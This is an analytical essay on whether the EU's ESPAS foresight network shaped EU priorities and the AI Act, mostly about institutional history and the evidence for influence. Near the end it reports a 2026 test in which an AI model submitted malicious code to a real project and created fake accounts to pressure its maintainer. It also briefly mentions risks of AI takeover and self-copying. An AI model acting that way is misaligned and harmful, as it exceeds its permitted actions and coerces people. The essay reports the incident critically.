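# ESPAS: its influence on EU policymaking and the criticisms of EU foresight

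## What ESPAS is and how its influence can be tested

The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS) is a network of officials from nine EU institutions and bodies who study long-term trends together. Every five years, before the European Parliament elections, they publish a Global Trends report meant to help the next EU leaders choose their priorities. The 2019 edition covers trends up to 2030, and the 2024 edition covers trends up to 2040.

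The network practises strategic foresight, the structured study of several possible futures in order to prepare for them or shape them. Foresight specialists do not claim to predict the future. They use the term "anticipatory governance" for a government's regular, organised use of foresight in policymaking. ESPAS has existed since the early 2010s, long enough to ask whether it has changed any decisions by EU leaders.

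### How the EU sets its agenda

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes almost all EU laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect every five years, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, then amend and adopt the proposals, jointly in most fields. The heads of state and government meet separately as the European Council, which sets the EU's general direction but passes no laws.

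Each election starts a new institutional cycle, with a new Commission and new political priorities. The priorities come from two documents. The European Council adopts the Strategic Agenda, which sets out its priorities for five years. The political guidelines are the programme that a candidate for Commission President presents to Parliament before it votes on the appointment. In 2024 the European Council agreed on an Agenda with three headings (a free and democratic Europe, a strong and secure Europe, and a prosperous and competitive Europe), and the Commission drew seven priorities from its President's guidelines.

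The Brussels think tank EPC (2024) pointed out that the EU treaty requires the European Council to define political directions and priorities but does not explicitly require a Strategic Agenda, and that no fixed procedure exists for writing one. The first Agenda dates from June 2014, when David Cameron, then British Prime Minister, opposed Jean-Claude Juncker's nomination as Commission President and asked the other leaders to agree on a document. There is therefore no formal step at which a Global Trends report has to be considered, so its influence depends on whether the people involved in drafting the Agenda read it.

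### Origin and working of ESPAS

The idea for ESPAS came from the European Parliament. In 2009 it called for an EU system of analysis similar to that of the US National Intelligence Council, which used to publish a survey of global trends after each presidential election, according to *Long-term strategic analysis for EU policy-making* (2013), a note from Parliament's research service, EPRS. James Elles, a British member, persuaded colleagues to write a pilot project into the 2010 budget. Oger (2022) traces what followed in *Développer la strategic foresight au sein des institutions politiques de l'Union européenne*, a master's thesis at the University of Liège. In EU budgeting, a pilot project tests an idea, and a preparatory action of up to three years prepares a successful one to become permanent. ESPAS went through both between 2010 and 2014. The preparatory action had €2 million for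 2012 to 2014, according to Bontoux (2022), in *ESPAS The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System*, a presentation from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

The European Parliament, the Commission, the Council and the European External Action Service (the EU's diplomatic service) founded ESPAS. The EU Institute for Security Studies wrote the first report, which appeared in April 2012. Think tanks then produced three studies, on the economy, society and geopolitics, and a synthesis followed in March 2015. Parliament had already recommended in October 2013 that ESPAS continue.

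Oger's interviewees nevertheless remember a slow start. The institutions were used to working apart, the aims were vague, and only Parliament had much political will behind the project. The Council's representatives came to meetings without a clear mandate. ESPAS picked up after 2014, when Juncker set up an in-house think tank at the Commission, the European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC), and its head, Ann Mettler, assigned a team to foresight. From then on, each institution paid for its own participation.

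Alongside its four founders, ESPAS now includes the European Economic and Social Committee, the Committee of the Regions, the Court of Auditors, the European Investment Bank and the Institute for Security Studies. A steering group of the members' secretaries-general, or their stand-ins, sets the direction, and Parliament provides the secretariat. It is less clear who chairs the group today, because ESPAS still lists the chair as the head of the EPSC, which the Commission abolished in 2019, and names no successor. Marc Angel, a Vice-President of Parliament, is politically responsible for Parliament's part in the network, according to *Opening remarks by Vice-President Marc Angel MEP*, which he gave at one of the annual conferences. Commissioner Glenn Micallef is responsible for foresight at the Commission.

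The 2024 edition of the network's Global Trends report was the fourth, and the next is due in early 2029. The network also holds an annual conference, issues a newsletter on early signs of change and maintains ORBIS, an online library of foresight studies. The latest conference, in November 2026, was about European security. The network's methods have widened, and Oger describes a move after 2019 from surveying trends to backcasting, in which participants choose a future they want and work back to the steps that would lead there.

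Bontoux calls ESPAS an "informal network at service level", meaning that it connects administrations, not politicians. It cannot propose, amend or delay a law, and decision-makers don't have to respond to its reports. Some people involved in ESPAS see this as a strength. Réchard (2020), writing for Parliament's research service, valued ESPAS as a "free space" for conversation about where the world is heading. Oger's interviewees were divided about its informality. It lets officials speak without defending their institution's line and builds the trust that sensitive material requires, but a more formal process would get more attention from politicians.

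In July 2013 Parliament's Budgets Committee wanted ESPAS to supply specific input for the EU's long-term budget. Such input had evidently not become routine nine years later, when a diplomat suggested to Oger that officials try running "foresight tests" when they draw up a budget.

### ESPAS and the EU's other foresight bodies

Several EU bodies do foresight under their own names, and credit for their work easily ends up with ESPAS, or the reverse.

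| Who | What they produce | For whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAS, nine institutions and bodies | Global Trends report, every five years | Leaders of all the EU institutions |
| Commission: Secretariat-General, with the Joint Research Centre | Strategic Foresight Report, since 2020; scenarios and other studies | The Commission's own policymaking |
| Parliament: Strategic Foresight and Capabilities Unit | Briefings and analyses | Members of Parliament |
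| Council secretariat: Analysis and Research Team | Research papers, some of them confidential | Mainly the European Council |

ESPAS's work does overlap with the Commission's own foresight. According to the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), the Commission prepares its Strategic Foresight Report with the member states, ESPAS and outside groups. Largely the same officials take part in both processes. Academic writing can blur the distinction further. The abstract of Schönlau's conference paper *Preparing for Multi-Level Futures* mentions the creation of ESPAS and then "five-yearly, as well as annual foresight reports" in one sentence, so a newcomer would think ESPAS publishes both, when the Commission publishes the annual ones.

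*Strategic foresight as a beacon for the new EU industrial policy* (2024), an article in the European Law Journal, credits foresight with helping to bring "resilience" and "open strategic autonomy" (roughly, the ability to act without depending on rivals) into the EU's industrial strategy. This is a substantial claim of uptake, the use of a foresight finding in an actual decision. But the article credits the Commission's Strategic Foresight Reports and new consultation structures, so it is evidence of ESPAS's influence only if someone can show that the ideas reached the Commission from ESPAS.

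### Five tests of influence

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether a Global Trends report influenced a decision.

1. Sequence: the report came before the decision. The second report, which Parliament's researchers had expected to greet the EU presidents taking office in 2014, was finished only that December, after Juncker had presented the political guidelines and taken office.
2. Trace: the text of the decision cites the report or takes over its wording. A footnote in the political guidelines would count, and so would a phrase that appeared nowhere else first.
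3. Distinctiveness: the report contained something that other sources did not. A warning about one particular dependency, absent from everyone else's forecasts that year, would qualify; "climate change is a major challenge" would not.
4. Testimony: officials say they used it. At the launch of the 2024 report the Commissioner then responsible for foresight, Šefčovič (2024), in *EVP Šefčovič speech on the ESPAS Global Trends Report*, told the audience of having just shared it with the other Commissioners. That is testimony of circulation, and the speech went on to express a belief that the report would be useful. Testimony of use would have to come afterwards.
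5. Counterfactual: the decision would have been different without the report. The nearest thing to proof would be a draft that lacked a commitment, a briefing on the report, and a final text that contained it.

A report that fails the sequence test cannot have influenced a policy, but passing it shows very little. Influence means that the policy would have been different without the report. Almost nobody can observe this counterfactual directly, so trace, distinctiveness and testimony serve as evidence for it. Each can mislead, because officials cite reports to justify choices they have already made, and the people best placed to testify often helped to write the report.

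Most claims for ESPAS's influence rest on weaker evidence, namely that a report and a later policy share a theme. *Future-Proofing Europe*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, calls earlier ESPAS reports "pivotal in anticipating key shifts in EU policy". Its first example is that the 2019 edition highlighted climate before the new Commission made the European Green Deal, its climate programme, central to its agenda. The report did come first, but without a citation or a witness, the shared theme doesn't show that the Commission would otherwise have chosen differently. By 2019 climate was a standard topic in surveys of the future, so the report and the policy may have had a common cause. The policy may even have influenced the report, because officials of the nine member bodies write the Global Trends report and know what their own institutions are planning. The think tank's other example is that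 the "2014 report" anticipated the Juncker Commission's interest in a stronger international role, but only the preliminary studies of 2012 and 2013 came early enough to do so.

One foresight official told Oger that the effect of foresight is diffuse, and that nobody should expect a published analysis to produce a political position within weeks. That is fair, so a test that finds no influence does not prove there was none, but it does not justify assuming influence either. If ideas from a report entered policy over several years, somebody should remember where they came across them, or some of the wording should show where they came from.

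### Did ESPAS lead the way to a foresight culture?

A network like ESPAS might change how institutions work without affecting any particular decision or law, for example by training officials or prompting administrations to set up their own foresight units. This is the kind of influence ESPAS claims most directly. It says it has "led the way in forging a new culture of foresight in the EU" and that many institutions, bodies and agencies have since developed their own foresight capacity.

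EU foresight is older than ESPAS. Bontoux's timeline begins in 1987 with Parliament's panel on science and technology, followed in 1989 by the Forward Studies Unit that Jacques Delors created at the Commission. Oger says this work declined after 2001, when a white paper on governance, drafted with the unit's staff, met political opposition and came to be seen as a failure. ESPAS therefore revived EU foresight more than it founded it. ESPAS does pass the sequence test for the present units in the Commission's Secretariat-General, Parliament's research service and the Council secretariat, which are all younger.

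Oger's evidence points mostly to causes other than ESPAS for these changes. The turning point was 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen's Commission gave a Vice-President responsibility for foresight and urged the other institutions to build up their own. Parliament and the Council secretariat then did so. Oger's interviewees in those two institutions' foresight units attributed this to the Commission's push and recent crises. One added that the Council's team was a late response to the creation of a permanent European Council President, whose office had needed long-term analysis for years. They did not name ESPAS as the trigger. ESPAS's own revival after 2014 had also depended on a new Commission, so part of the influence ran from the Commission to ESPAS.

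ESPAS can more confidently claim to have helped the new units learn. The Council's team had about ten people in 2022, few of them foresight experts, and relied on exchanges within the network. It also hired Florence Gaub, a researcher who had already worked for ESPAS. Oger describes a virtuous circle in which meetings improve each institution's skills and better skills improve the joint work. The effect is modest but believable, and the interviews support it. Without ESPAS, the units would probably still have appeared after 2019, but with less experience to draw on.

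The evidence comes from a small group of people. Eamonn Noonan, who has written the network's history, was an analyst in Parliament's foresight unit, according to his profile at RUSI, a British defence institute (*Eamonn Noonan*). Noonan (2020), a briefing for Parliament, calls ESPAS "administrative-level cooperation" meant to promote longer-term thinking, a more cautious description than leading the way to a new culture. A second history, *The ESPAS network and the growth of EU foresight*, appeared in an issue of the European Law Journal (vLex, 2024). Oger is an outsider, but all seven interviewees had worked for EU institutions. *Introduction* (2024), which opens the same journal issue, notes that scholars of EU law and policymaking have so far taken limited interest in the subject.

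Schönlau, an official at the Committee of the Regions who also does research at KU Leuven, has asked how and why foresight became an institution. A seminar notice from ARENA, a research centre at the University of Oslo, describes strategic foresight in this research project as a "policy tool and narrative". As a narrative, foresight may appeal to institutions because it raises their standing, whatever they do with the findings, and this could help explain why foresight units have spread. Schönlau's paper on the Committee of the Regions describes a consultative body that uses foresight partly to strengthen its credibility, and one of Oger's interviewees thought that Parliament had backed ESPAS partly to gain influence in EU politics.

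Two specialists who want ESPAS to grow think that more units have not led to much more uptake. On the day of the 2025 ESPAS conference, Borges de Castro and Schmertzing, fellows at the Greek think tank ELIAMEP, welcomed the institutions' stronger tools but wrote that the insights had "not sufficiently permeated" policymaking, above all in national capitals. The causes they listed included poor links to decision-makers and a habit of avoiding politically charged topics. *Embedding the Future in the European Union* (Giusti, 2025) finds that foresight is still mainly used to set agendas and formulate policy. If so, a Global Trends report is most likely to have influenced the five-year priorities.

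## Global Trends reports and the EU's five-year priorities

Three Commissions have taken office since ESPAS began work, and the Global Trends report came before the political guidelines of only the last two.

| Commission | Global Trends report | Strategic Agenda | Political guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juncker | 25 March 2015 | 27 June 2014 | 15 July 2014 |
| First von der Leyen | April 2019 | 20 June 2019 | 16 July 2019 |
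| Second von der Leyen | 15 April 2024 | 27 June 2024 | 18 July 2024 |

### The Juncker Commission

ESPAS's *Global Trends to 2030* (2015) was published eight months after Juncker's guidelines but closely matches them. Nine of Juncker's ten priorities have a counterpart in its executive summary, including investment, the digital single market, the euro area and migration. ESPAS also called for a genuine "Energy Union", a term that Juncker had already used in the guidelines and that Donald Tusk, then Polish Prime Minister, had promoted in April 2014. If anyone borrowed ideas, it was ESPAS, which is unsurprising because Commission officials sat on the task force that guided the work. But a reader who did not know the dates might think the 2015 report was highly influential.

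The preliminary studies of 2012 and 2013 appeared in time for Juncker's team to use them, and some of their ideas may have reached the team directly. However, ESPAS then had little political weight outside the European Parliament.

### The two von der Leyen Commissions

The next report, with Florence Gaub as lead author, reused the title *Global Trends to 2030* with a new subtitle (Gaub, 2019). It was well timed, appearing about a month before EU leaders discussed an outline of the Strategic Agenda at Sibiu, in Romania. They nominated Ursula von der Leyen on 2 July, and she presented the guidelines two weeks later. With so little time to write a five-year programme, her team may well have drawn on ready-made analysis. It may equally have drawn on the demands of the party groups whose votes she needed, since Parliament approved her by only nine votes.

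ESPAS published its fourth report on 15 April 2024 (EPRS, 2024), again before EU leaders adopted the Strategic Agenda, but by only ten weeks. The leaders had begun debating the Agenda at Granada the previous October, so much of the discussion had already taken place. Officials who knew the report's drafts could have passed ideas on earlier, however.

*Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024) analyses ten trends and ends with a chapter on strategic choices. Its subtitle is *Choosing Europe's future*, and three months later von der Leyen gave the new guidelines the title *Europe's Choice*. The similar wording does not prove that the report influenced the guidelines, because "choice" is a common word in an election year. Stephen Quest, who chaired ESPAS at the time, was more careful than some of its advocates. In the foreword, he credited the network with a "nudge" effect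 on the institutions' own foresight capacity and hoped that the incoming leaders would use the report, but he did not claim that earlier editions had shaped anyone's priorities.

### How much do matching themes prove?

The table below pairs each Commission priority with the nearest headline trend in that year's report. The trends for 2019 come from the summary of ESPAS's *Global Trends to 2030*. The pairings are an editorial judgement and come from neither ESPAS nor the Commission.

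| Commission priority | Nearest ESPAS trend | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **2019** | | |
| European Green Deal | Humanity's growing ecological footprint | Clear |
| An economy that works for people | Transformation of economic models and societies | Clear |
| A Europe fit for the digital age | New uses and misuses of technology | Clear |
| The European way of life (migration, security, rule of law) | Pressure on liberal democracies | Partial |
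| A stronger Europe in the world | Global power shifts; strained global governance | Clear |
| A new push for democracy | Pressure on liberal democracies | Clear |
| **2024** | | |
| Sustainable prosperity and competitiveness | Threats to growth; energy transition; technology | Clear |
| Defence and security | Geopolitical competition and hybrid warfare | Clear |
| People, societies and the social model | Inequality; ageing; changes in work | Clear |
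| Quality of life (food, water, nature) | Environmental degradation | Partial |
| Democracy and values | Threats to democracy | Clear |
| A global Europe | Geopolitical competition | Clear |
| Delivering together (EU budget and reform) | None | None |

Ten clear matches out of thirteen looks impressive until one tries the same exercise with the wrong report. The 2015 report, written for the previous cycle, matches all six priorities of 2019, including the one on the European way of life, because it has a passage on migration. (Its executive summary is also longer than the 2019 list of trends, which makes matches easier to find.)

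NATO's 2023 *Strategic Foresight Analysis* matches the EU's seven priorities of 2024 nearly as well as ESPAS's report does, although NATO's analysts were writing for military planners and had no reason to help von der Leyen draft a programme. The NATO report groups 171 trends into climate, resources, technology, geoeconomics, human affairs and the global commons, with a changing international order at the centre, according to Marton (2026) in *Strategic Foresight in Foreign and Security Policy*. These headings clearly match four of the priorities, and a fifth if "human affairs" covers social policy. ESPAS's report has six clear or partial matches.

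So any competent survey of global trends would have produced most of the matches. Noonan and colleagues themselves note a high degree of continuity with earlier editions. The trends change slowly, but the order of the priorities has changed a great deal, with the Green Deal first in 2019 and competitiveness first now. If a Global Trends report had a distinctive effect, it should show in that order. But Noonan and colleagues do not rank the ten trends, and they found that the climate situation was getting worse, with the world likely to overshoot the Paris Agreement's temperature target. Climate more plausibly moved down the list because the 2024 election shifted Parliament to the right and because of worry about European industry.

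The report's strategic choices are hardly easier to trace, because its summary puts them as questions. Noonan and colleagues ask, for instance, how much economic risk policymakers will accept in return for geopolitical and technological sovereignty, and whether the EU's economic model needs a major update. Almost any programme is compatible with the report, so a Commission that put climate first and one that put industry first could both say they had answered these questions. Quest presents the absence of prescriptions as a virtue, and a network of nine institutions may be unable to publish a report that includes them.

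### What the current Commission has delivered

The Commission's seven priorities differ widely in how many initiatives they contain. Parliament's research service (EPRS) tracks these initiatives twice a year, and its latest study, *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* (2026), counts 423 that have been announced. Half of them, 211, come under prosperity and competitiveness. Defence and security account for one in seven and social fairness for one in ten, which leaves about a quarter for the other four priorities together. The Commission inherited 159 of the 423, more than a third, from earlier mandates, so the 2024 report can hardly have prompted them.

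The Commission has also made heavy use of "omnibus" packages, which amend several existing laws at once, mostly to simplify them. EPRS counts twelve so far, with a thirteenth due before the end of 2026. These packages are perhaps the closest thing to an answer to ESPAS's question of how EU regulation can encourage innovation while still guarding against harm. But business groups and national governments had been asking for lighter rules for years, so the Commission did not need a foresight report to know about the demand.

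By comparison, the influence of the report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian Prime Minister, is easy to trace. Von der Leyen requested it in 2023, Draghi delivered it in September 2024, and the following January the Commission presented a "Competitiveness Compass" that expressly built on its analysis. The report made specific recommendations to the person who had requested it. It came out after the guidelines, so publishing before them was evidently not essential. The ESPAS report did come out before them, but von der Leyen had not requested it and it made no specific recommendations.

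### Was the Green Deal an example of foresight?

Like CFG, Giusti cites the European Green Deal as an achievement of foresight, calling it "a prime example of strategic foresight in action". Giusti writes that the EU explored scenarios for sustainability, energy and social change to frame its climate policies.

If that is right, somebody ran those scenarios and passed the results to the people who drafted the Green Deal, but Giusti names neither the exercise nor the drafters. The supporting footnote cites the Green Deal communication itself and the Commission's 2023 Strategic Foresight Report, which appeared more than three years later. It also describes sustainability and the climate crisis leading to more use of foresight, rather than foresight shaping the Green Deal. The Commission's first Strategic Foresight Report cannot have informed the Green Deal either, because it dates from September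 2020 and the Green Deal from December 2019.

The Commission's long-term climate strategy, published in November 2018, is a better candidate for foresight that influenced the Green Deal. Its supporting analysis compared eight scenarios for cutting emissions by 2050, and the strategy proposed the goal of climate neutrality that the Green Deal later took up. Such scenario modelling counts as foresight on a broad definition, so Giusti may be right about foresight in general. But the strategy weakens the case for ESPAS, because the Commission proposed the Green Deal's central goal five months before the 2019 Global Trends report came out.

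### Why findings do not reach decisions

The complaint that EU foresight is used too little comes largely from people who practise it or want more of it. In remarks printed in the *Houjarray Declaration 2023* (2023), Ricardo Borges de Castro, then at the think tank EPC, said, "Use it!" In this view, plenty of foresight already existed, but too little of it became policy.

Borges de Castro and Fabian Zuleeg, EPC's chief executive, argue in an EPC article that public bodies mostly use foresight to identify problems and risks, and often never turn the findings into policies, plans or strategies. They want foresight to become "forethought", which would include options for action and a direct link to political leaders. ESPAS, by design, does not turn its findings into policies, plans or strategies.

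As a remedy, Zuleeg and Borges de Castro want foresight staff to work closely with political leaders and still tell them what they do not want to hear, though they partly recognise the difficulty of doing both. They cite the way armies use intelligence in battle as an inspiration. But a commander may learn within hours that ignoring good intelligence was a mistake, while a Commission President who ignores a trend to 2040 will have left office long before that date.

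In *Strategic Foresight and Policy Evaluation*, De Vito and Taffoni (2023) compare Wales, Portugal and the EU and find that governments tend to run foresight as one-off exercises while setting the agenda or formulating a policy. Governments seldom return to it when they evaluate the results, so officials don't learn which assumptions failed. The timing of these exercises also doesn't show that they influence the agenda, since an institution can hold a workshop on future trends and then adopt priorities without using its findings.

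Christoph Meyer of King's College London argues in an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, that the quality of analysis matters less than decision-makers' willingness to use it. Meyer cites warnings that proved right, including a 1990 US intelligence estimate on the break-up of Yugoslavia and a 2009 analysis by the EU's civilian intelligence unit that imagined something like the Arab uprisings. The most useful foresight upsets existing policies and may expose weaknesses that leaders feel they lack the money or political capital to fix. Bureaucracies have ways of hiding such work.

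Giusti also gives a political explanation, which is that systematic foresight would leave politicians less room for manoeuvre. They would have to give up some policies that please voters immediately for policies based on an analysis of the future. Giusti thinks the EU is better placed than a national government to accept this, since its leaders depend less directly on quick results. Giusti also cites research by Benjamin Leruth suggesting that the Commission leans towards the long term and the European Council towards the short term. If so, ESPAS should have more influence on the Commission's political guidelines than on the European Council's Strategic Agenda.

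Both explanations fit confidential warnings or binding plans better than they fit ESPAS. Meyer is writing about intelligence, where a report may warn a minister that a particular policy is about to fail. A Global Trends report describes broad developments, such as ageing populations and competition between great powers. Leaders can welcome such findings and carry on as before, and a report without prescriptions does not limit their choices.

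Weak demand and the lack of anyone responsible for follow-up seem more likely causes in ESPAS's case. Marton, a former Slovak diplomat who represented Slovakia in the EU-wide network of national foresight officials, surveyed its members in 2025. Officials from nine countries answered. Almost 80% saw supporting decisions as the main purpose of their foresight work, but respondents generally reported few or no cases in which it had fed into one. Two thirds blamed limited demand from policymakers, two thirds a lack of clear ownership and follow-up, and 44% a lack of staff or expertise. The sample is small, and people who produce foresight may be inclined to blame the policymakers they produce it for. Still, Marton heard similar concerns in nine interviews in Brussels in March 2026, with fifteen people from EU institutions, think tanks and a member state's representation. One interviewee described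 political leaders' attitude as "We will do foresight when we have time for it."

Marton also describes a case, unflattering to the profession, in which support for foresight fell once it had to compete with other priorities. In a project on the future of drones, experts answered a Delphi survey, in which participants revise their judgements over several rounds. Asked what would separate winners from losers in the technological arms race, they initially put foresight among the top priorities. When later rounds made them refine the ranking, it dropped to the bottom of the shortlist.

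Something similar happened in the Commission after the 2024 report. Five months after Šefčovič's launch speech, von der Leyen unveiled the new Commission's structure without explicitly mentioning foresight, as Borges de Castro (2024) pointed out in *The new Commission needs better mechanisms to anticipate the crises to come*. Responsibility for foresight passed from a Vice-President whose title included it to the Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport. Borges de Castro instead wanted a directorate for "strategic futures and priorities" at the top of the Commission. By late 2025, Borges de Castro and Schmertzing were asking the institutions to review what had and had not worked in their previous ten years of foresight.

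### Influence on thinking, and the Better Regulation rules

Defenders of foresight reply that critics look for its influence too late in the process, because a trends report changes how officials see a problem well before anyone drafts a text. Van Woensel (2024), in *Foresight in EU policy‐making*, similarly presents foresight as a way to improve policy analysis so that decisions can adapt to unexpected events. Marton adds that it would be unfair to judge foresight only by political follow-up, which depends on other people, though he concedes that foresight will struggle to keep its support without any follow-up.

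This reply is partly right. Officials who have spent months discussing long-term trends with colleagues from eight other bodies probably do think differently afterwards. But the officials who write a Global Trends report are not usually the ones who choose the priorities, and ESPAS aims to do more than raise awareness. The introduction to its 2019 report describes foresight as "much more about shaping the future than predicting it". Interviews with the people who drafted the guidelines and the Strategic Agendas could settle whether ESPAS influenced those documents.

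Foresight is now part of Better Regulation, the Commission's rules for preparing and reviewing EU laws. Before proposing a major law, Commission staff normally write an impact assessment, which defines the problem and compares options. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an independent body within the Commission, checks the assessment's quality, and its remit has included foresight since January 2020. The Commission's handbook for this work has a chapter on foresight, Tool #20. It recommends using megatrends (large long-term changes such as ageing) to define the problem, and scenarios to test how each option would perform in different futures.

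That gives foresight a regular place in lawmaking, which ESPAS's reports have never had. It is weaker than the arrangement in Wales, where a 2015 law requires public bodies (48 by De Vito and Taffoni's count) to show that they have considered the long term. Tool #20 is also less useful for evaluating existing laws, the stage De Vito and Taffoni consider most neglected.

Few figures exist on the actual use of foresight. In its annual report for 2022, the Board judged that 18 impact assessments had taken adequate account of it. De Vito and Taffoni quote this number but not the total that the Board examined, so the share cannot be calculated from their account. The Board's judgement also does not show whether foresight changed the preferred option. Even a clear success would be hard to credit to ESPAS, because the methods and data come mainly from the Joint Research Centre. An impact assessment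 also begins only once the Commission is considering a particular law. Foresight at that stage can improve how the Commission carries out a priority, but the Commission has usually chosen its priorities by then.

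## Digital policy and the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, and places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. The last two Global Trends reports discuss AI, and the EU institutions kept extensive records of how they wrote the law, so it is possible to check whether ESPAS influenced it.

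### What the Global Trends reports say about AI

In the 2019 report, Gaub treats technology as a "catalyst", a trend that moves faster and less predictably than a megatrend. The boldest claim is that machine intelligence "is beginning to rival human intelligence", but the discussion that follows is mostly about the economy. Gaub expected machines to gradually take over repetitive and mechanical work, with drivers, mail sorters and telephone operators among the hardest hit. Gaub also warned that Europe risked falling behind China and the United States and leaving them to define the field.

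Gaub presents the policy choices as questions, asking whether Europeans want to become "the shapers of digital ethics", whether they are ready for "hyper-progress", and whether they are willing to "invest, de-regulate, anticipate, and legislate". Deregulating and legislating usually conflict, and Gaub does not choose between them.

Loss of control over AI appears in a pair of scenarios for 2030. If Europe acts, humans steer AI and an international agreement keeps them in charge of lethal decisions in war. If it does not, "the unchecked evolution of superintelligence replaces human intelligence". This was a startling possibility for a network of EU institutions to raise in 2019, but it gets only half a sentence, Gaub gives no source for it, and none of the report's policy questions is about it. Elsewhere, Gaub assures readers that robots replacing jobs does not mean robots dominating humans.

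Noonan and colleagues wrote the 2024 report after the release of ChatGPT and discussed AI at greater length. They thought generative AI, which produces text and images, could be the biggest disruptor since the EU's founding, and said that 60% of workers in advanced economies were in jobs highly exposed to AI. They suggested that it could become "a peer in human collaboration" towards 2040. The dangers they listed included misuse by malign actors, the erosion of people's ability to tell what is true and, as an "extreme risk", AI "taking over" and causing real catastrophes. They also doubted that existing policy tools could keep up. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) paraphrased this as an "unprecedented governance challenge", although Noonan and colleagues had called it only a "pressing" one.

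The warning about AI taking over is one sentence long, and the chapter on strategic choices does not mention it. Its questions are what lawmakers should regulate and how, whether privacy law needs redrafting, and how far the EU should pick industrial champions.

### How these expectations have held up

Gaub's headline has proved more accurate than the details. AI now rivals human intelligence at many tasks, but it was doing programming and office work before it replaced most drivers, and it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Gaub also reproduced a 2015 World Economic Forum survey in which technology executives and experts expected a tipping point for "AI and white-collar jobs" in 2025. That forecast was closer to what happened than the report's own list of threatened occupations.

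Events have overtaken the 2024 report faster. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The problem, which concerns prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Noonan and colleagues had imagined such a "peer" towards 2040, but in mathematics, at least, it arrived in less than three years.

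No AI takeover has occurred, but there have been smaller losses of control. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test in July 2026 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. Noonan and colleagues were right to include the risk, but their report gave a new Commissioner no reason to expect such incidents before the end of the current term.

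### Where the AI Act came from

| Date | AI policy | ESPAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2018 | Commission communication on AI | |
| June 2018 | Commission appoints an expert group on AI | |
| April 2019 | Expert group publishes ethics guidelines | *Global Trends to 2030* |
| July 2019 | Von der Leyen promises AI legislation | |
| October 2019 | | Conference on the 2019 report |
| February 2020 | White Paper | |
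| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| December 2022 | Council position, with rules for general-purpose AI | |
| June 2023 | Parliament position, with rules for "foundation models" | |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | |
| March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act | |
| April 2024 | | *Global Trends to 2040* |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models begin to apply | |
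| November 2025 | Commission proposes to delay the high-risk rules | |
| May 2026 | Parliament and Council negotiators provisionally agree on the delay | |

EU policy on AI cannot have originated in the 2019 report, because Parliament had already asked for legislation on robotics in February 2017, and the European Council had invited the Commission that October to propose an approach to AI. Noonan (2019) presented Gaub's report on the blog of Parliament's research service on 8 April 2019, the same day the Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines.

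The timing is consistent with a narrower claim of influence. Gaub's report came three months before von der Leyen promised to propose legislation within 100 days of taking office, which was a bigger step than issuing guidelines. The Commission met that deadline with a consultation paper, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), instead of a proposed law. The paper built on the 2018 AI strategy and carried out von der Leyen's promise of a European approach to AI's "human and ethical implications".

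The later documents point to the same origins. In the memorandum attached to its 2021 proposal, the Commission cited von der Leyen's promise, the White Paper, and requests from the European Council and Parliament. Its impact assessment drew on an outside study of costs and on a public consultation about the White Paper, with 1,215 responses. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give a law's reasons, refer to the expert group's guidelines and repeat their seven principles. Neither the memorandum nor the recitals mention ESPAS.

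The AI Act and ESPAS both use the term "human-centric", but ESPAS most likely took it from the Commission. Gaub wanted Europe to set the agenda for "human-centric technology and ethical uses of AI", and the Act's first article refers to "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The Commission's think tank, the EPSC, had already used the term in a 2018 paper subtitled *Towards a European Strategy for Human-Centric Machines*. Gaub cites that paper, and cites another EPSC publication for the sentence about human-centric technology. The EPSC's head also chaired ESPAS at the time.

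The worry about global competition was not new either. *Artificial Intelligence* (Craglia, Annoni and colleagues, 2018), a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, had already examined the EU's place in the AI race. The most distinctive AI claim in Gaub's report, superintelligence by 2030, did not appear in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

The delay to the high-risk rules has little to do with foresight either. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and business groups wanted more time. The negotiators agreed to postpone the rules to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

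### Did anyone anticipate general-purpose models?

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It classed software for screening job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters. A general-purpose model can do both jobs and thousands of others, so it has no single intended purpose, and the proposal had no rules for it. OpenAI had released such a model, GPT-3, ten months earlier, so the Commission could have noticed the problem without a forecast.

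ChatGPT only partly explains why the EU went on to regulate general-purpose AI. France, which was chairing the Council, proposed requirements for it in May 2022. National ministers adopted a position containing such requirements on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is too short a time to have negotiated it. Some officials had therefore seen the gap before ChatGPT's release, but they were still responding to existing products, and the ministers left the details for later. Parliament's stricter rules followed in June 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the final agreement added a special tier for models with "systemic risk".

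The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. One recital lists the risks in question, among them problems of human control and models that copy themselves, and attributes the list to "international approaches". Parliament approved this text a month before ESPAS published its sentence about AI "taking over". On loss of control, the legislators were both earlier and more specific than the foresight network. (In their chapter on technology, Noonan and colleagues cite the EU's two recent laws on online platforms as evidence that it can act quickly, but not the AI Act.)

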